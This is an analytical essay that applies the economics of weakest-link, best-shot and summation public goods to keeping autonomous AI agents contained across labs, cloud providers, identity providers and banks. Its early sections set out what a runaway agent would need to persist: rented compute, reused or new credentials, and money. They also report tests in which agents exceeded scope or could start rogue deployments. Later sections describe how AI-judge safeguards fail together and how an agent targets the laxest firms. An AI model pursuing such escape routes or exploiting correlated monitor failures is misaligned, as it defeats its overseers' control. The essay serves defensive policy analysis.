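# Containing autonomous AI agents as a weakest-link public good

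## What it takes to contain an AI agent that can move between companies

Agent containment means keeping an AI agent within the systems, money and permissions its operators intended, and stopping it if it goes beyond them. An AI agent is software built around an AI model that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) give making phone calls and buying goods online as examples. They point out that an agent deals directly with the outside world, such as a flight booking site, whereas a chatbot deals only with its user. An agent can also work from a loose request, while conventional software needs exact instructions.

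Engineers turn a model into an agent by surrounding it with software that lets it use outside tools or break a task into parts. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls this software a scaffold. The tools matter a great deal for containment because a model without them can only produce text, whereas a model with a web browser, a command line and a payment card can do much of what a remote employee can do.

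An agent may exceed its limits because it misreads a vague instruction, follows hidden commands that an attacker planted in a web page, or pursues a goal that its developers never meant to train into it. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess whether the agents used inside those companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* found that they plausibly could start a small one but lacked the means to make it highly robust against security and monitoring. METR expected that robustness to rise substantially within months, and the models have improved since. Because participation was voluntary and any company could have withdrawn silently, the exercise is better evidence about what agents could do than about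 how well the whole industry would respond.

### What an agent would need to keep going

The extreme case is a self-sovereign agent, which the 2026 paper *Self-Sovereign Agent* defines as a system that sustains its own operation with no human sponsor. It acquires and spends resources such as funds, computing credits and paid services, and it can move or copy itself between infrastructures, so no single party could easily shut it down. In practice, such an agent needs somewhere to run, accounts that other services will accept, and money.

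If an agent runs only on its operator's machines, the operator can stop it by switching them off. To keep running after that, the agent would need a computer somewhere else. It might copy the model onto rented servers, which for a large model need specialised and expensive chips. Or it might rent a modest server for the scaffold and pay for access to a model that another company runs.

An agent moving between companies would also need credentials, which a service accepts as proof of who is asking. These include passwords, digital certificates and API keys (long codes that let one program use another company's service). An agent begins with the credentials its operator supplied, and may open new accounts or come across old ones. Scientific American reported on tests in which the UK AI Security Institute ran seven models 122 times and found 19 actions, in 10 of the runs, that went outside the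 intended scope. Some agents left behind accounts and materials that later agents could reuse. Seventeen of the 19 actions came from a single model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, so they are weak evidence about agents in general. The testers had also deliberately switched on internet access, so no agent broke out of the test environment. The leftover accounts still matter for containment, because switching off an agent does not close the accounts it opened.

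An agent would also need money for servers and most other things it could use. It might spend its operator's funds, sell work online or steal. Cryptocurrency would let it pay without a bank, and some developers of "agentic wallets" claim that this makes an agent autonomous. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, rejects the claim because administrators can still shut down the servers on which the agent runs, even though a wallet removes the need for a human to approve each payment.

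### Which company controls what

All of these necessities come from companies, and each kind of company has its own means of refusing them.

The AI lab, the company that develops and often runs the model, can isolate and monitor the agent. Isolation means running the agent in a sandbox, an environment with limited access to files and networks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) finds that leading labs have converged on this practice. It cites Anthropic's reasoning that a sandbox must restrict both files and network connections, because a compromised agent could use unrestricted access to one to escape the limit on the other. It also reports that OpenAI's coding agent Codex runs with network access off by default and can edit files only in its current workspace. Monitoring means watching what the agent does and intervening in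 time, with an off switch that the agent cannot reach. The lab is usually the first barrier, and an intrusion at the model-hosting company Hugging Face tested that barrier in July 2026. When another business runs the agent on its own machines, that business takes on part of the lab's job.

The cloud provider's main precaution is the know-your-customer check, which means verifying who customers are before renting computers to them. Banks already have to make such checks. In 2023 Egan and Heim, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, recommended that the US government extend them to companies that sell computing for AI. They wanted to know who was developing the most powerful models, but the same check would also make it harder for an agent to rent a server under an invented name. A cloud provider can also monitor how customers use its machines,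 supply isolated environments for their agents, and cut off a server that an agent isn't authorized to use.

An identity provider vouches for account holders so that other services don't have to investigate each one themselves. Its precautions are to issue credentials carefully and revoke them quickly. Casper and Mindermann recommend credentials that cover a narrow set of actions, expire after a limited time and cannot pass from one agent to another. If the cloud provider also ties them to a particular computing environment, a stolen copy won't work elsewhere. A credential should also be traceable to somebody who can be held responsible. Chan and colleagues note that an agent is not a legal entity, and they propose "identity binding", which means checking the identity of a person or company and linking it to the agent, much as a licence plate links a car to its driver. The link also has to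 last. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that reputation records are of little use if an agent with a bad record can return under a new identity.

Even a good identity system cannot contain an agent by itself, because a properly identified agent can still escape a leaky sandbox. Khan (2026), in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity*, concludes that identity does not prevent misuse where the limits on what an agent can execute are weak, and adds that developers have tried most of these systems only in pilots, not under sustained attack.

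Banks and payment firms can check who opens an account, hold or refuse a suspicious payment, and ask a human to approve a large one. In October 2026, Abdullahi reported in *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns* that major US banks were restricting AI agents' access to customer accounts for security reasons. These restrictions mainly protect the banks' own customers, but they may also hinder a runaway agent trying to pay for servers.

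Casper and Mindermann state that no single actor can ensure that agents are reliable, secure and trustworthy. They say that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability for developers. If they are right, a good part of the containment problem is economic, because the precautions exist but someone has to find them worth paying for.

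### Why no company buys containment for itself alone

Economists call something a public good if everyone in a group benefits from it, whether or not they helped pay for it, and one member's benefit does not reduce another's. Successful containment fits this description well. Suppose a bank freezes the account a runaway agent uses to pay for its servers. The cloud provider is rid of an intruder, the lab avoids a scandal, and the companies the agent might have attacked next are safer, but the bank cannot charge any of them for the benefit.

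Those benefits to others are an externality, an effect of one party's choice on others that the party neither pays for nor is paid for. Externalities can also be harmful. A lab that notices an escape a day late harms everyone downstream, and the harm may be large. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, advises companies that run agents to plan for damage that spreads outside the company. The advice is sensible, but following it does not make a company pay for the damage it causes others.

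Free riding means contributing less because others' contributions protect you too. An identity provider might put off building a faster way to revoke credentials because it knows the big labs monitor their agents closely. If its budget is limited and ordinary password thieves are a real threat, its managers can reasonably leave runaway agents to the labs.

In a hypothetical example, a lab, a cloud provider, an identity provider and a bank value successful containment at $20 million, $8 million, $4 million and $4 million respectively. The lab has the most at stake because it owns the agent. Without any precautions, the chance of containing the agent is 10 per cent. Each firm can buy one precaution for $2 million, and each precaution raises that chance by 20 percentage points.

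The bank's precaution is worth 0.8 million to the bank (20 per cent of 4 million) and costs 2 million, so the bank does not buy it, even though it is worth 6.4 million to the other three firms. The identity provider would gain and spend the same amounts as the bank, and the cloud provider would gain only 1.6 million from its own precaution. Only the lab, which gains 4 million, would gain more from its precaution than it costs.

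| Firm | Value of containment | Net benefit if only the lab pays | Net benefit if all four pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| Cloud provider | 8 | 2.4 | 5.2 |
| Identity provider | 4 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Bank | 4 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Total | 36 | 8.8 | 24.4 |

The outcome in which only the lab pays is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no firm gains by changing its choice alone. The lab would lose by dropping its precaution, and each of the others would lose by adding one. The agent then stays contained 30 per cent of the time. If all four firms paid, it would stay contained 90 per cent of the time and every firm, including the bank, would be better off. But a promise to pay would not be enough, because once the other three had paid, the bank could save 2 million by breaking its word and lose only 0.8 million in protection. The firms would need a contract, a regulator or some other reason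 to keep their promises.

Real companies do better than this, since many precautions also bring a private return. If the bank's new control also prevented 2.5 million of ordinary fraud, more than its cost of 2 million, the bank would buy it even if it ignored the risk of runaway agents. But this also skews companies' choices towards precautions that benefit themselves. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, an article on the website of the security writer Bruce Schneier, similarly observes that most advice on agents concerns how an organisation can defend itself, because organisations will pay for that and consultancies and cloud companies compete to sell it. The article leaves risks to the whole system to governments, but finds little sign that governments are addressing them.

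In March 2025, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues asked in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* whether AI safety in general is a global public good, like a stable climate or the eradication of disease. They argue that markets may supply too little of it, because a company bears the whole cost of its safety measures but captures only part of the benefit. They add that a particular safety tool may not be a public good, since a company can keep the tool to itself even when the safety it produces reaches everyone. They also caution that talk of shared responsibility must not excuse the leading developers. That worry is fair here too, because more than half of the value of containment in the example above goes to the lab.

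Safety is a public good, but how much each company's effort contributes depends on how the separate precautions combine. Security may follow the sum of all efforts, the smallest of them or the largest. The four-firm example assumed for simplicity that every precaution adds the same 20 points whatever the other firms do, which is often wrong. Freezing an account achieves little if the agent can open another at a laxer bank, and a perfect sandbox at the lab might make the bank's efforts unnecessary. How precautions combine also affects which companies underinvest and what would correct it. Agents that move between companies are too new to have left much of a record, so much of the evidence on these questions has to come from older problems such as botnets, stolen credentials and payment scams.

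## Three ways that separate efforts add up to security

Economists traditionally treated the amount of a public good as the sum of what group members contribute. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Jack Hirshleifer (1983) compared this summation rule with two alternatives. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets the smallest amount that anyone provides, as when each person looks after one link of a chain and can spoil the result for all. Under the best-shot rule, everyone gets the largest amount that anyone provides. Hirshleifer thought this rule suited situations where a single prize is overwhelmingly important and any member might win it for the whole community.

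Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the three rules to computer systems and illustrates them with a city's defenses. If the builders all work on one wall and the city's safety depends on its overall strength, their efforts add up. If the wall varies in height and attackers climb over the lowest stretch, safety depends on the laziest builder. If the city has several walls, only the highest matters. Varian adds that many real systems mix these cases.

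### A model of who makes the effort

In Varian's model, party i chooses an effort xᵢ, which costs it cᵢ per unit, and receives a benefit vᵢ if the system works. F stands for the combined effort, and P(F) for the chance of success that it produces. On average, party i therefore gains

vᵢ · P(F) − cᵢ · xᵢ

F is the sum of the efforts, the smallest effort or the largest, depending on the rule. P rises with F, but each further unit of effort adds less than the one before. Varian compares the Nash equilibrium with the social optimum, which is the set of efforts that maximises the sum of everyone's gains.

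Suppose the lab, cloud provider, identity provider and bank again value containment at $20 million, $8 million, $4 million and $4 million. Instead of a single precaution, each can now buy as much effort as it likes at $1 million a unit. The chance of containing the agent is P(x) = 1 − e^(−x), where x is their combined effort. Each unit removes about 63 per cent of the remaining risk, so the chance rises from zero with no effort to 63 per cent with one unit, 86 per cent with two and 95 per cent with three.

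A firm that had to contain the agent alone would add effort until the benefit of a little more equalled its cost. The slope of P is e^(−x), so a firm with a stake of v million would stop where v · e^(−x) = 1, which gives x = ln v. This stand-alone effort is ln 20 = 3.00 for the lab, ln 8 = 2.08 for the cloud provider, and ln 4 = 1.39 for both the identity provider and the bank. These efforts give chances of success of 95, 87.5 and 75 per cent respectively. If effort cost c million a unit, stand-alone effort would be ln(v/c), so it depends on the firm's ratio of benefit to cost.

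### Summation: the lab does all the work

In the first case, the four efforts add up. The lab wants a total of 3.00 and will supply whatever the others don't. At that total, another dollar of effort would bring the cloud provider only 40 cents of extra protection, and the bank and the identity provider only 20 cents each, so none of the three spends anything. In the only equilibrium, the lab supplies all 3.00 units and the agent stays contained 95 per cent of the time. Varian proves more generally that when efforts add up, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost determines the system's reliability and the others free ride.

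The optimal total effort x, based on the full $36 million at stake, solves 36 · e^(−x) = 1. This gives x = ln 36 = 3.58 and a success rate of 97.2 per cent. The shortfall here costs the group only about $0.2 million because the lab alone holds more than half of the value.

Free riding can also leave the work to a firm with higher costs. If the cloud provider could supply effort at half the lab's cost, its ratio of benefit to cost would double to 16. That would still be below the lab's 20, so the lab would still do all the work, although the group would save money if the cloud provider did it instead.

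The order in which firms commit matters too. If the lab could bind itself in advance to spend nothing, the cloud provider would supply its own 2.08 units. The lab would then have an 87.5 per cent chance of keeping its $20 million without spending anything. That chance is worth $17.5 million, compared with the $16 million the lab would be left with if it did the job itself. Varian shows more generally that when efforts add up, letting parties commit one after another never improves reliability and may reduce it. The lab's commitment would be hard to believe, though, because once the cloud provider had spent its money, the lab would gain by adding to the total.

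### Best shot: the wrong firm may end up doing the work

Under the best-shot rule, a second effort adds nothing unless it exceeds the first. At the optimum, one firm supplies 3.58 units and the rest supply none. Varian treats the equilibrium as the same as under summation and considers it obvious that only the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost will contribute.

The cloud provider could instead supply 2.08 units and the lab nothing. The lab again has an expected benefit of $17.5 million without spending anything. It couldn't build on the cloud provider's work to improve protection, and its best attempt on its own would cost $3 million and leave it with $16 million, so it stays out. The cloud provider can't do better either, because nobody else is protecting it, and the two smaller firms are happy with free protection. The agent stays contained 87.5 per cent of the time, compared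 with 95 per cent if the lab does the work.

Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, work out which parties can end up as the sole contributor. Each party is indifferent between free riding and doing the job itself at some level of protection by others. A party can be the sole contributor if its effort alone provides enough protection to reach that level for every other party. The lab's level is a success rate of about 80 per cent, because 80 per cent of $20 million is the $16 million it could have by acting alone. The lab would therefore free ride if only the cloud provider were working, with a success rate of 87.5 per cent, but would step in if only the bank were working, with a rate of 75 per cent.

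A side payment can sometimes determine who contributes to the public good. Cornes and Hartley give an example with two equally rich players, either of whom might be the one to contribute. If the player who expects to contribute gives half of its income to the other, the other becomes the only possible contributor and both end up better off. This works because richer players in their model want more of the public good. In Varian's model, wealth has no such effect, so the player would have to pay the other directly for its effort.

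Firms in equal positions may fail to settle which of them will make the effort. Barbieri and Malueg (2014), in *Group efforts when performance is determined by the "best shot"*, study players who know one another's costs and choose their efforts partly at random, each hoping that someone else will do more. As the number of active players grows, each tends to do less, and the best effort among them also tends to fall.

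### Weakest link: many possible outcomes

Under the weakest-link rule, any effort above the lowest is wasted. Each firm will match the least active of the others, but only up to its own stand-alone effort. That limit is 1.39 for the bank and the identity provider, so the lab and the cloud provider gain nothing by supplying more. In the best equilibrium, all four firms therefore supply ln 4 = 1.39 and contain the agent 75 per cent of the time.

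Every lower common effort is an equilibrium too. Suppose all four firms supply 0.5, which contains the agent 39 per cent of the time. If the bank alone did more, the minimum would stay at 0.5 and the bank would waste the extra money. If it did less, it would lose protection worth more than the money it saved. The same reasoning applies to the other firms and to any common effort from 1.39 down to zero. At zero, no firm spends anything because none can help by acting alone. Cornes and Hartley prove that there is always such a range, from zero up to the lowest stand-alone effort.

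Raising the minimum by one unit costs $4 million in total, because all four firms have to pay. The optimum therefore solves 36 · e^(−x) = 4, which gives each firm an effort of ln 9 = 2.20 and a success rate of 89 per cent. This is below the 97.2 per cent optimum under summation, where one firm's payment is enough to raise protection for everyone.

In the table, net benefit is the expected value of containment to the four firms minus everything they spend, in millions of dollars.

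| Rule and equilibrium | Effort | Success rate | Success rate at the optimum | Net benefit | Net benefit at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | Lab 3.00 | 95% | 97.2% | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| Best shot, lab works | Lab 3.00 | 95% | 97.2% | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| Best shot, cloud provider works | Cloud provider 2.08 | 87.5% | 97.2% | 29.4 | 31.4 |
| Weakest link, best equilibrium | 1.39 each | 75% | 88.9% | 21.5 | 23.2 |
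| Weakest link, worst equilibrium | None | 0% | 88.9% | 0 | 23.2 |

Moving from the best weakest-link equilibrium to the optimum would benefit the group but not every member. The lab would gain about $2 million and the cloud provider $0.3 million, while the bank and the identity provider would each lose about $0.26 million. Hirshleifer (1985), correcting *From weakest-link to best-shot*, similarly found that in a two-person group, one person can gain beyond the highest equilibrium only at the other's expense. The bank and the identity provider would therefore refuse an agreement that simply required everyone to do more. The lab could afford to compensate them, or a court or regulator could change their incentives. Varian analyses which liability rules would do so.

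### Why equal firms need not underinvest

Under the weakest-link rule, a public good need not suffer from free riding. Suppose the same $36 million of value is split equally, so each of the four firms has $9 million at stake. Every firm's stand-alone effort is now ln 9 = 2.20, which equals the social optimum. A firm that does less than the others gets less protection, so it cannot free ride on them. When all four raise the minimum together, each pays a quarter of the cost and receives a quarter of the benefit, so each wants the level that is best for the group. Varian shows that this holds for any number of identical parties.

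Two firms of different sizes will want the same level of protection if they have the same ratio of benefit to cost. This would be true, for example, if the lab had five times as much at stake as the bank and its precautions also cost five times as much.

So a weakest-link group falls short either because its members have unequal ratios of benefit to cost or because they have settled on a worse equilibrium than they could have had. The two problems need different remedies. A bank with too little at stake needs a payment or a penalty before it will do more, while four equal firms stuck at a low level only need good reason to expect more from one another.

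Unequal stakes have the opposite effect under summation. If each firm has $9 million at stake, no firm wants a total effort above 2.20, and the success rate falls to 89 per cent, well below the 97.2 per cent optimum. In the original four-firm example, the lab's much larger stake nearly closed that gap. Hirshleifer concluded that underprovision tends to be milder under the weakest-link rule than under summation, and worse under best shot. His ranking of weakest link and summation holds for equal firms. It is reversed in the original example, where even the best weakest-link equilibrium is 14 percentage points below its optimum and the summation equilibrium is only two points below. Hirshleifer's ranking is therefore a poor guide to a group in which a lab has far more to lose than a bank.

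Hirshleifer used the weakest-link rule to explain why disasters bring out so much apparently unselfish behaviour. When a community's survival depends on each person doing their duty, even a selfish person has a reason to do it. In Varian's model, that reason disappears if they expect someone else to fail.

### Why adding firms can make the group less reliable

Adding a link to a chain can lower the minimum effort or leave it unchanged. Suppose a fifth firm with only $2 million at stake joins the original four, and its failure alone would let the agent through. Its stand-alone effort is ln 2 = 0.69, so the success rate in the best equilibrium falls from 75 to 50 per cent. The optimal success rate falls only from 89 to 87 per cent. A fifth firm with $10 million at stake would leave the best equilibrium unchanged.

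Varian makes the general argument with parties that value success equally but have different costs of effort. Under the weakest-link rule, the party with the highest cost determines the best equilibrium. Reliability therefore tends to fall as the group grows, because a larger group is more likely to include a party with a very high cost. Under summation, the party with the lowest cost does the work, so reliability tends to rise as the group grows and becomes more likely to include a party with a very low cost.

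Suppose every firm values containment at $10 million and a unit of effort is equally likely to cost anything between $1 million and $3 million. In the best weakest-link equilibrium, the average success rate is 80 per cent with one firm, 74 per cent with four and 72 per cent with nine. The weakest-link optimum depends on the average cost rather than the highest, so its average success rate stays at 80 per cent however many firms there are. Under summation, the equilibrium success rate rises to 86 per cent with four firms and 88 per cent with nine. Liu and Sandler (2024), in *Public goods, group size, and provision aggregation*, examine a much wider range of rules and likewise find that the effect of group size depends on how contributions combine.

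In Varian's weakest-link model, having more firms does not by itself reduce security, since forty firms with the same ratio of benefit to cost can be as secure as four. This assumes that each firm knows what the others will do.

### When firms are unsure of one another

Hirshleifer and Varian both expected a weakest-link group to reach its best equilibrium, since every member prefers it to the lower ones. Varian adds that the best equilibrium is the only outcome if the parties commit in turn and can see earlier commitments, because each party knows that the next one will match it, up to the level that the least interested party wants. Cornes and Hartley point out that laboratory experiments have not supported the idea that groups reliably find the best equilibrium.

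Doubt about the other firms could reduce the bank's effort, because that effort is useful only if each of them does at least as much. If the bank thinks there is a probability p that they will all supply 1.39, and that otherwise at least one will supply nothing, its best effort x satisfies 4 · p · e^(−x) = 1, so x = ln(4p). Suppose it believes that each of the three other firms is 80 per cent likely to do its part, independently of the rest. The chance that all three will is then only 51 per cent, and the bank's best effort falls from 1.39 to 0.72. With seven such partners, it would do nothing. Its partners may have the same doubts, and each firm's caution then gives the others good reason to be more cautious.

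One likely source of doubt is that firms do not know what precautions cost other firms. Barbieri and Malueg (2011), in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information and the "Weakest Link" Aggregator Function*, study a group in which each player knows only its own cost. In the best equilibrium, wherever a lower cost leads a player to contribute more, a player with unit cost c chooses the contribution g at which

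v′(g) = c / H(c)

Here v′(g) is how much the player values a little more of the public good, and H(c) is the chance that every other player has a cost no higher than c and will therefore contribute at least as much. Dividing by a probability below one makes the right-hand side larger, so the player behaves as though its cost were higher than it is. Barbieri and Malueg prove that even the best equilibrium is inefficient, although the players are identical before they learn their costs.

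When players don't know one another's costs, the group can provide much less of the public good. In one version of the main example, costs lie between 0 and 1 and average 0.2, and no player would want more than one unit of the good even if it were free. The group provides an average of 0.6 units with two players, 0.2 with four and none with five. If the players knew one another's costs and settled on their best equilibrium, they would provide an average of 0.67 units with two players, 0.50 with four and 0.44 with five.

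If one player's costs become likely to be higher, everyone does less, including players whose own costs haven't changed. Conversely, Barbieri and Malueg (2019), in *On the voluntary provision of "weakest-link" public goods*, find that an improvement in even one player's likely costs benefits all of them. Lowering the bank's costs could therefore lead the lab to do more too under the weakest-link rule, but would give the lab no reason to do more under summation. Making costs more similar helps less reliably. Barbieri and Malueg's 2011 paper has one example in which a narrower spread of costs improves the best equilibrium and another in which it makes the best equilibrium worse.

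Talking can solve the problem if the players disclose enough. Barbieri and Malueg show that when players can announce their exact costs before contributing, honest announcements are an equilibrium, and everyone then contributes the amount that the player with the highest cost prefers. A player gains nothing by understating its cost, because the others are already willing to match the most it wants to contribute, and overstating its cost would only lower its own protection. But if players can announce only whether their costs are likely to be high or low, honest announcements are no longer an equilibrium, because every player wants to seem likely to have low costs so that the others will contribute more. Other firms would therefore learn little from a bank's vague assurance that its controls are affordable.

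### Between the weakest link and the sum

Many systems don't follow any of the three rules exactly. For example, a strong precaution at one company may partly make up for a weak one elsewhere. Arce and Sandler (2001) call a public good "weaker-link" if increasing a smaller contribution helps more than an equal increase in a larger one, and "better-shot" if it helps less. Hirshleifer suggested ranking the contributions from smallest to largest and giving each a weight, with the largest weight on the smallest contribution. Setting every weight to one gives summation, and giving weight only to the smallest contribution gives the weakest-link rule.

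Cornes and Hartley use a single formula that covers the whole range. With equal weights on all parties, it is

F = (x₁^ρ + x₂^ρ + … + xₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ determines how well one party's effort can replace another's. Summation is the case ρ = 1. The formula approaches the weakest-link rule as ρ falls towards minus infinity and the best-shot rule as ρ rises towards plus infinity. At least for the type of preferences that Cornes and Hartley examine, the equilibria are essentially the same as in the best-shot game when ρ is large enough, with only one party contributing.

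The weakest-link end is less robust. For values of ρ below one, Cornes and Hartley find a single equilibrium instead of a range, apart from the trivial one in which nobody does anything. They show that, for identical players, this equilibrium generally approaches a weakest-link outcome worse than the best one as ρ falls, and that the outcome gets worse as the number of players grows.

This happens because a little flexibility in the rule weakens each firm's incentive. Under an exact weakest-link rule, a firm that cuts its effort to one unit below the others lowers everyone's protection, including its own, by a full unit. If the rule is only nearly exact, the other firms' efforts make up for part of the cut. When all four firms raise their efforts by one unit, protection rises by about one unit, so the four firms' separate effects must add up to about one. Each firm therefore gets only part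 of a unit of protection for each unit of effort it adds.

In the four-firm example, a firm with a stake of v million stops adding effort when its own effect on combined effort equals e^x / v. These effects sum to 1 across the four firms, so e^x · (1/20 + 1/8 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 1 and x = 0.39. The agent then stays contained only 32.5 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent in the best equilibrium under the exact rule. Four equal firms with $9 million each would contain it 56 per cent of the time instead of 89. The result that equal firms need not underinvest therefore depends on a strict minimum, in which no firm's effort can make up even slightly for a lapse at another.

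## Which rule applies to labs, clouds, identity providers and banks

Containment mixes all three rules. A layer is a group of companies that supply the same thing an agent would need, such as computing, identity or payments. A runaway agent needs only one bank to give it an account, so protection within a layer is close to weakest link. But if the agent needs something from every layer, a single layer that shuts it out completely will stop it, so protection across layers is close to best shot.

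The lab is a special case because an agent starts inside one lab and can't look for a laxer one. For any given agent, then, the lab layer has only one company. But the public has to worry about every lab's agents, and one careless lab is enough to let an agent out.

Detection is close to best shot too. Once one company has spotted a runaway agent and warned the others, a second company that spots it an hour later adds little. *Information Sharing as a Critical Best Practice for the Sustainability of Cyber Peace*, a chapter on cooperation in cybersecurity, cites the political economist Elinor Ostrom and colleagues on groups that shared the cost of providing information, which they describe as a public good. But acting on a warning is separate from detection, and an agent can still use any company that ignores the warning.

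The security of software that many companies share depends partly on summation, the total of everyone's efforts. Anderson and Moore (2006), in *The Economics of Information Security*, note that one careless programmer can introduce a flaw, while finding flaws may depend on everyone's combined testing. They conclude that software companies should hire more testers and fewer but better programmers. After someone writes a fix, every company still has to install it.

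| Function | Closest rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping agents inside the labs | Weakest link across labs | One escape from any lab is enough |
| Refusing service within a layer | Weakest link | The agent needs only one willing company |
| Refusing service across layers | Best shot | One closed layer stops an agent that needs them all |
| Detecting an agent and warning others | Best shot | The first good warning can serve everyone |
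| Finding flaws in shared software | Summation | Each company's testing may find something the others missed |
| Installing repairs, acting on warnings | Weakest link | The agent can use any company that hasn't done so |

### The chance of getting through every layer

Let q be the chance that an agent gets past a particular company. A layer stops the agent only if every company in it does, so the agent's overall chance of success is

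product over layers of [1 − product over firms of (1 − q)]

Suppose there are three layers, for computing, identity and payments, with ten companies in each, and each company has a q = 10 per cent chance of letting the agent in. The chance that all ten companies in a layer turn the agent away is 0.9¹⁰, or 34.9 per cent, so the agent gets through that layer 65.1 per cent of the time. Its chance of getting through all three is 0.651³, or 27.6 per cent.

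If every bank cuts its q to 1 per cent, the agent gets through the payments layer 9.6 per cent of the time and succeeds overall 4.1 per cent of the time. If nine banks do this but the tenth has a q of 50 per cent, the overall success rate goes back up to 23 per cent, erasing most of the benefit of the other nine banks' work.

The formula is less strict than an exact weakest-link or best-shot rule. Ten fairly good banks are riskier than one, because the agent gets ten chances, and the weaker layers still help when the banks are strong. But the formula has the same effect on incentives as the exact rules. Starting from 10 per cent everywhere, the first bank to cut its q to 1 per cent lowers the agent's overall chance by 1.5 percentage points. The last bank to do so lowers it by 3.5 points, because the agent no longer has an easy alternative. Banks' precautions therefore make one another more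 valuable. Precautions in different layers make one another less valuable. If the identity providers have already cut their q to 1 per cent, the first bank's improvement lowers the agent's chance by only 0.2 points.

A bank may therefore hold back either because it expects other banks to be lax or because it expects the identity providers to be strict.

### When companies fail together

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the companies fail independently. The same multiplication is the usual argument for defence in depth, which means using several protections in case one fails. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the calculation needs correcting when failures are not independent. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues propose four layers of defence for markets in which AI agents trade. They too expect the layers to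 be robust only if their failures are largely uncorrelated.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques that each fail 10 per cent of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but 10 per cent of the time if they are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the techniques add nothing.

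Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured where real safeguards fall between these extremes, using 560 agent actions that a safeguard ought to block. A set of fixed rules missed 13.4 per cent of them, and an AI model acting as a judge missed 10.5 per cent. If their misses were independent, about 1.4 per cent of the actions would get past both, and 1.3 per cent did. With two AI judges that each missed 10.5 per cent, 1.1 per cent would get past both if their misses were independent, but 5.2 per cent did.

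Some of this overlap may arise because certain cases are hard for any judge. Yang could not determine how much, and estimates ranged from 32 to 62 per cent depending on the method. Also, no attacker was adapting to the safeguards, so even the rules and the judge might fail together more often in practice.

A safeguard can also improve without making the group safer. When Yang added cloud-computing rules to the fixed set, the set's misses fell by 20 per cent on the stricter count, but the new rules caught nothing that a panel of three AI judges had let through. A bank that buys a better fraud detector may likewise catch only more of the agents that the identity providers would have stopped anyway.

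Developing systems separately doesn't guarantee that they will fail independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. It also reports that Nogueira and colleagues studied code from twelve AI models and found that a majority vote among five programs from different models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

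Companies can also share a supplier. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) describes agents that decide which money-laundering alerts to close and which to escalate, using models that outside providers can update on their own schedule. In Han's credit experiment, a routine update moved an applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to cross the decision threshold. If many banks relied on the same provider, one update could weaken all their checks on the same day.

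A shared credential can have a similar effect. If clouds and banks rely on an identity provider's check and make none of their own, an agent that fools the identity provider gets past all three layers. In the example, this would raise its chance of success from 27.6 to 65.1 per cent.

Shared failures within a layer can help containment. If all ten banks use the same check, an agent that fails at one bank fails at all of them, so it gets through the payments layer 10 per cent of the time instead of 65. If each layer has its own common check, and the three checks fail independently, the agent gets through all three layers 0.1 per cent of the time. If all thirty companies use the same check, that rises to 10 per cent. On these numbers, the companies in each layer should share a good check that differs from those used in other layers.

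This assumes that sharing a check doesn't make it easier to beat, which may be too optimistic. Nagaraj and Lee (2026) note in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that a model used by many agents is an attractive target, since the attacker's reward can grow with the number of agents while the cost of the attack stays the same.

Nagaraj and Lee also show why adding more agents does not spread this risk. In their model, each agent causes some harm of its own, and a common shock, such as a flaw in the shared model, sometimes harms all of them. They measure risk by the average loss per agent in the worst cases. As the number of agents grows, this approaches

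M · p / (1 − τ) + μ

Here M is the loss per agent from the common shock, p is the chance of the shock, μ is the average of the separate losses, and 1 − τ is the share of cases that count as the worst. The formula holds when p is no larger than 1 − τ. With a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million per agent, the shock adds $200,000 per agent to the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of cases. As the number of agents grows, the separate losses average out, but the $200,000 per agent remains.

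A similar floor applies to containment. In the earlier case, strong banks hold the agent's chance of success to 4.1 per cent. If there is also a 5 per cent chance that a shared flaw lets the agent past every company at once, its chance of success rises to 8.9 per cent. Further work by the banks could not bring that below 5 per cent unless it removed the shared flaw.

### An agent that chooses its targets

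In the layer formula, q is fixed and the agent can try every company. A capable agent might instead focus on the companies most likely to let it through, and the companies might change their efforts in response.

*The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2017) models this kind of contest. Two sides decide how much force to send to each target, and the larger force wins it. The defender must win every target to hold a weakest-link network, but only one to hold a best-shot network. Containment fits the model with the agent as the defender, because the agent must get past at least one company in every layer. The companies, as the attackers, win if they shut the agent out of one entire layer.

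In equilibrium, the companies put effort into at most one layer at a time and cover every company in it. The agent tries at most one company per layer. Both sides choose partly at random, since the other side could exploit a predictable plan. The companies are more likely to defend a layer with few members, because there are fewer companies to cover.

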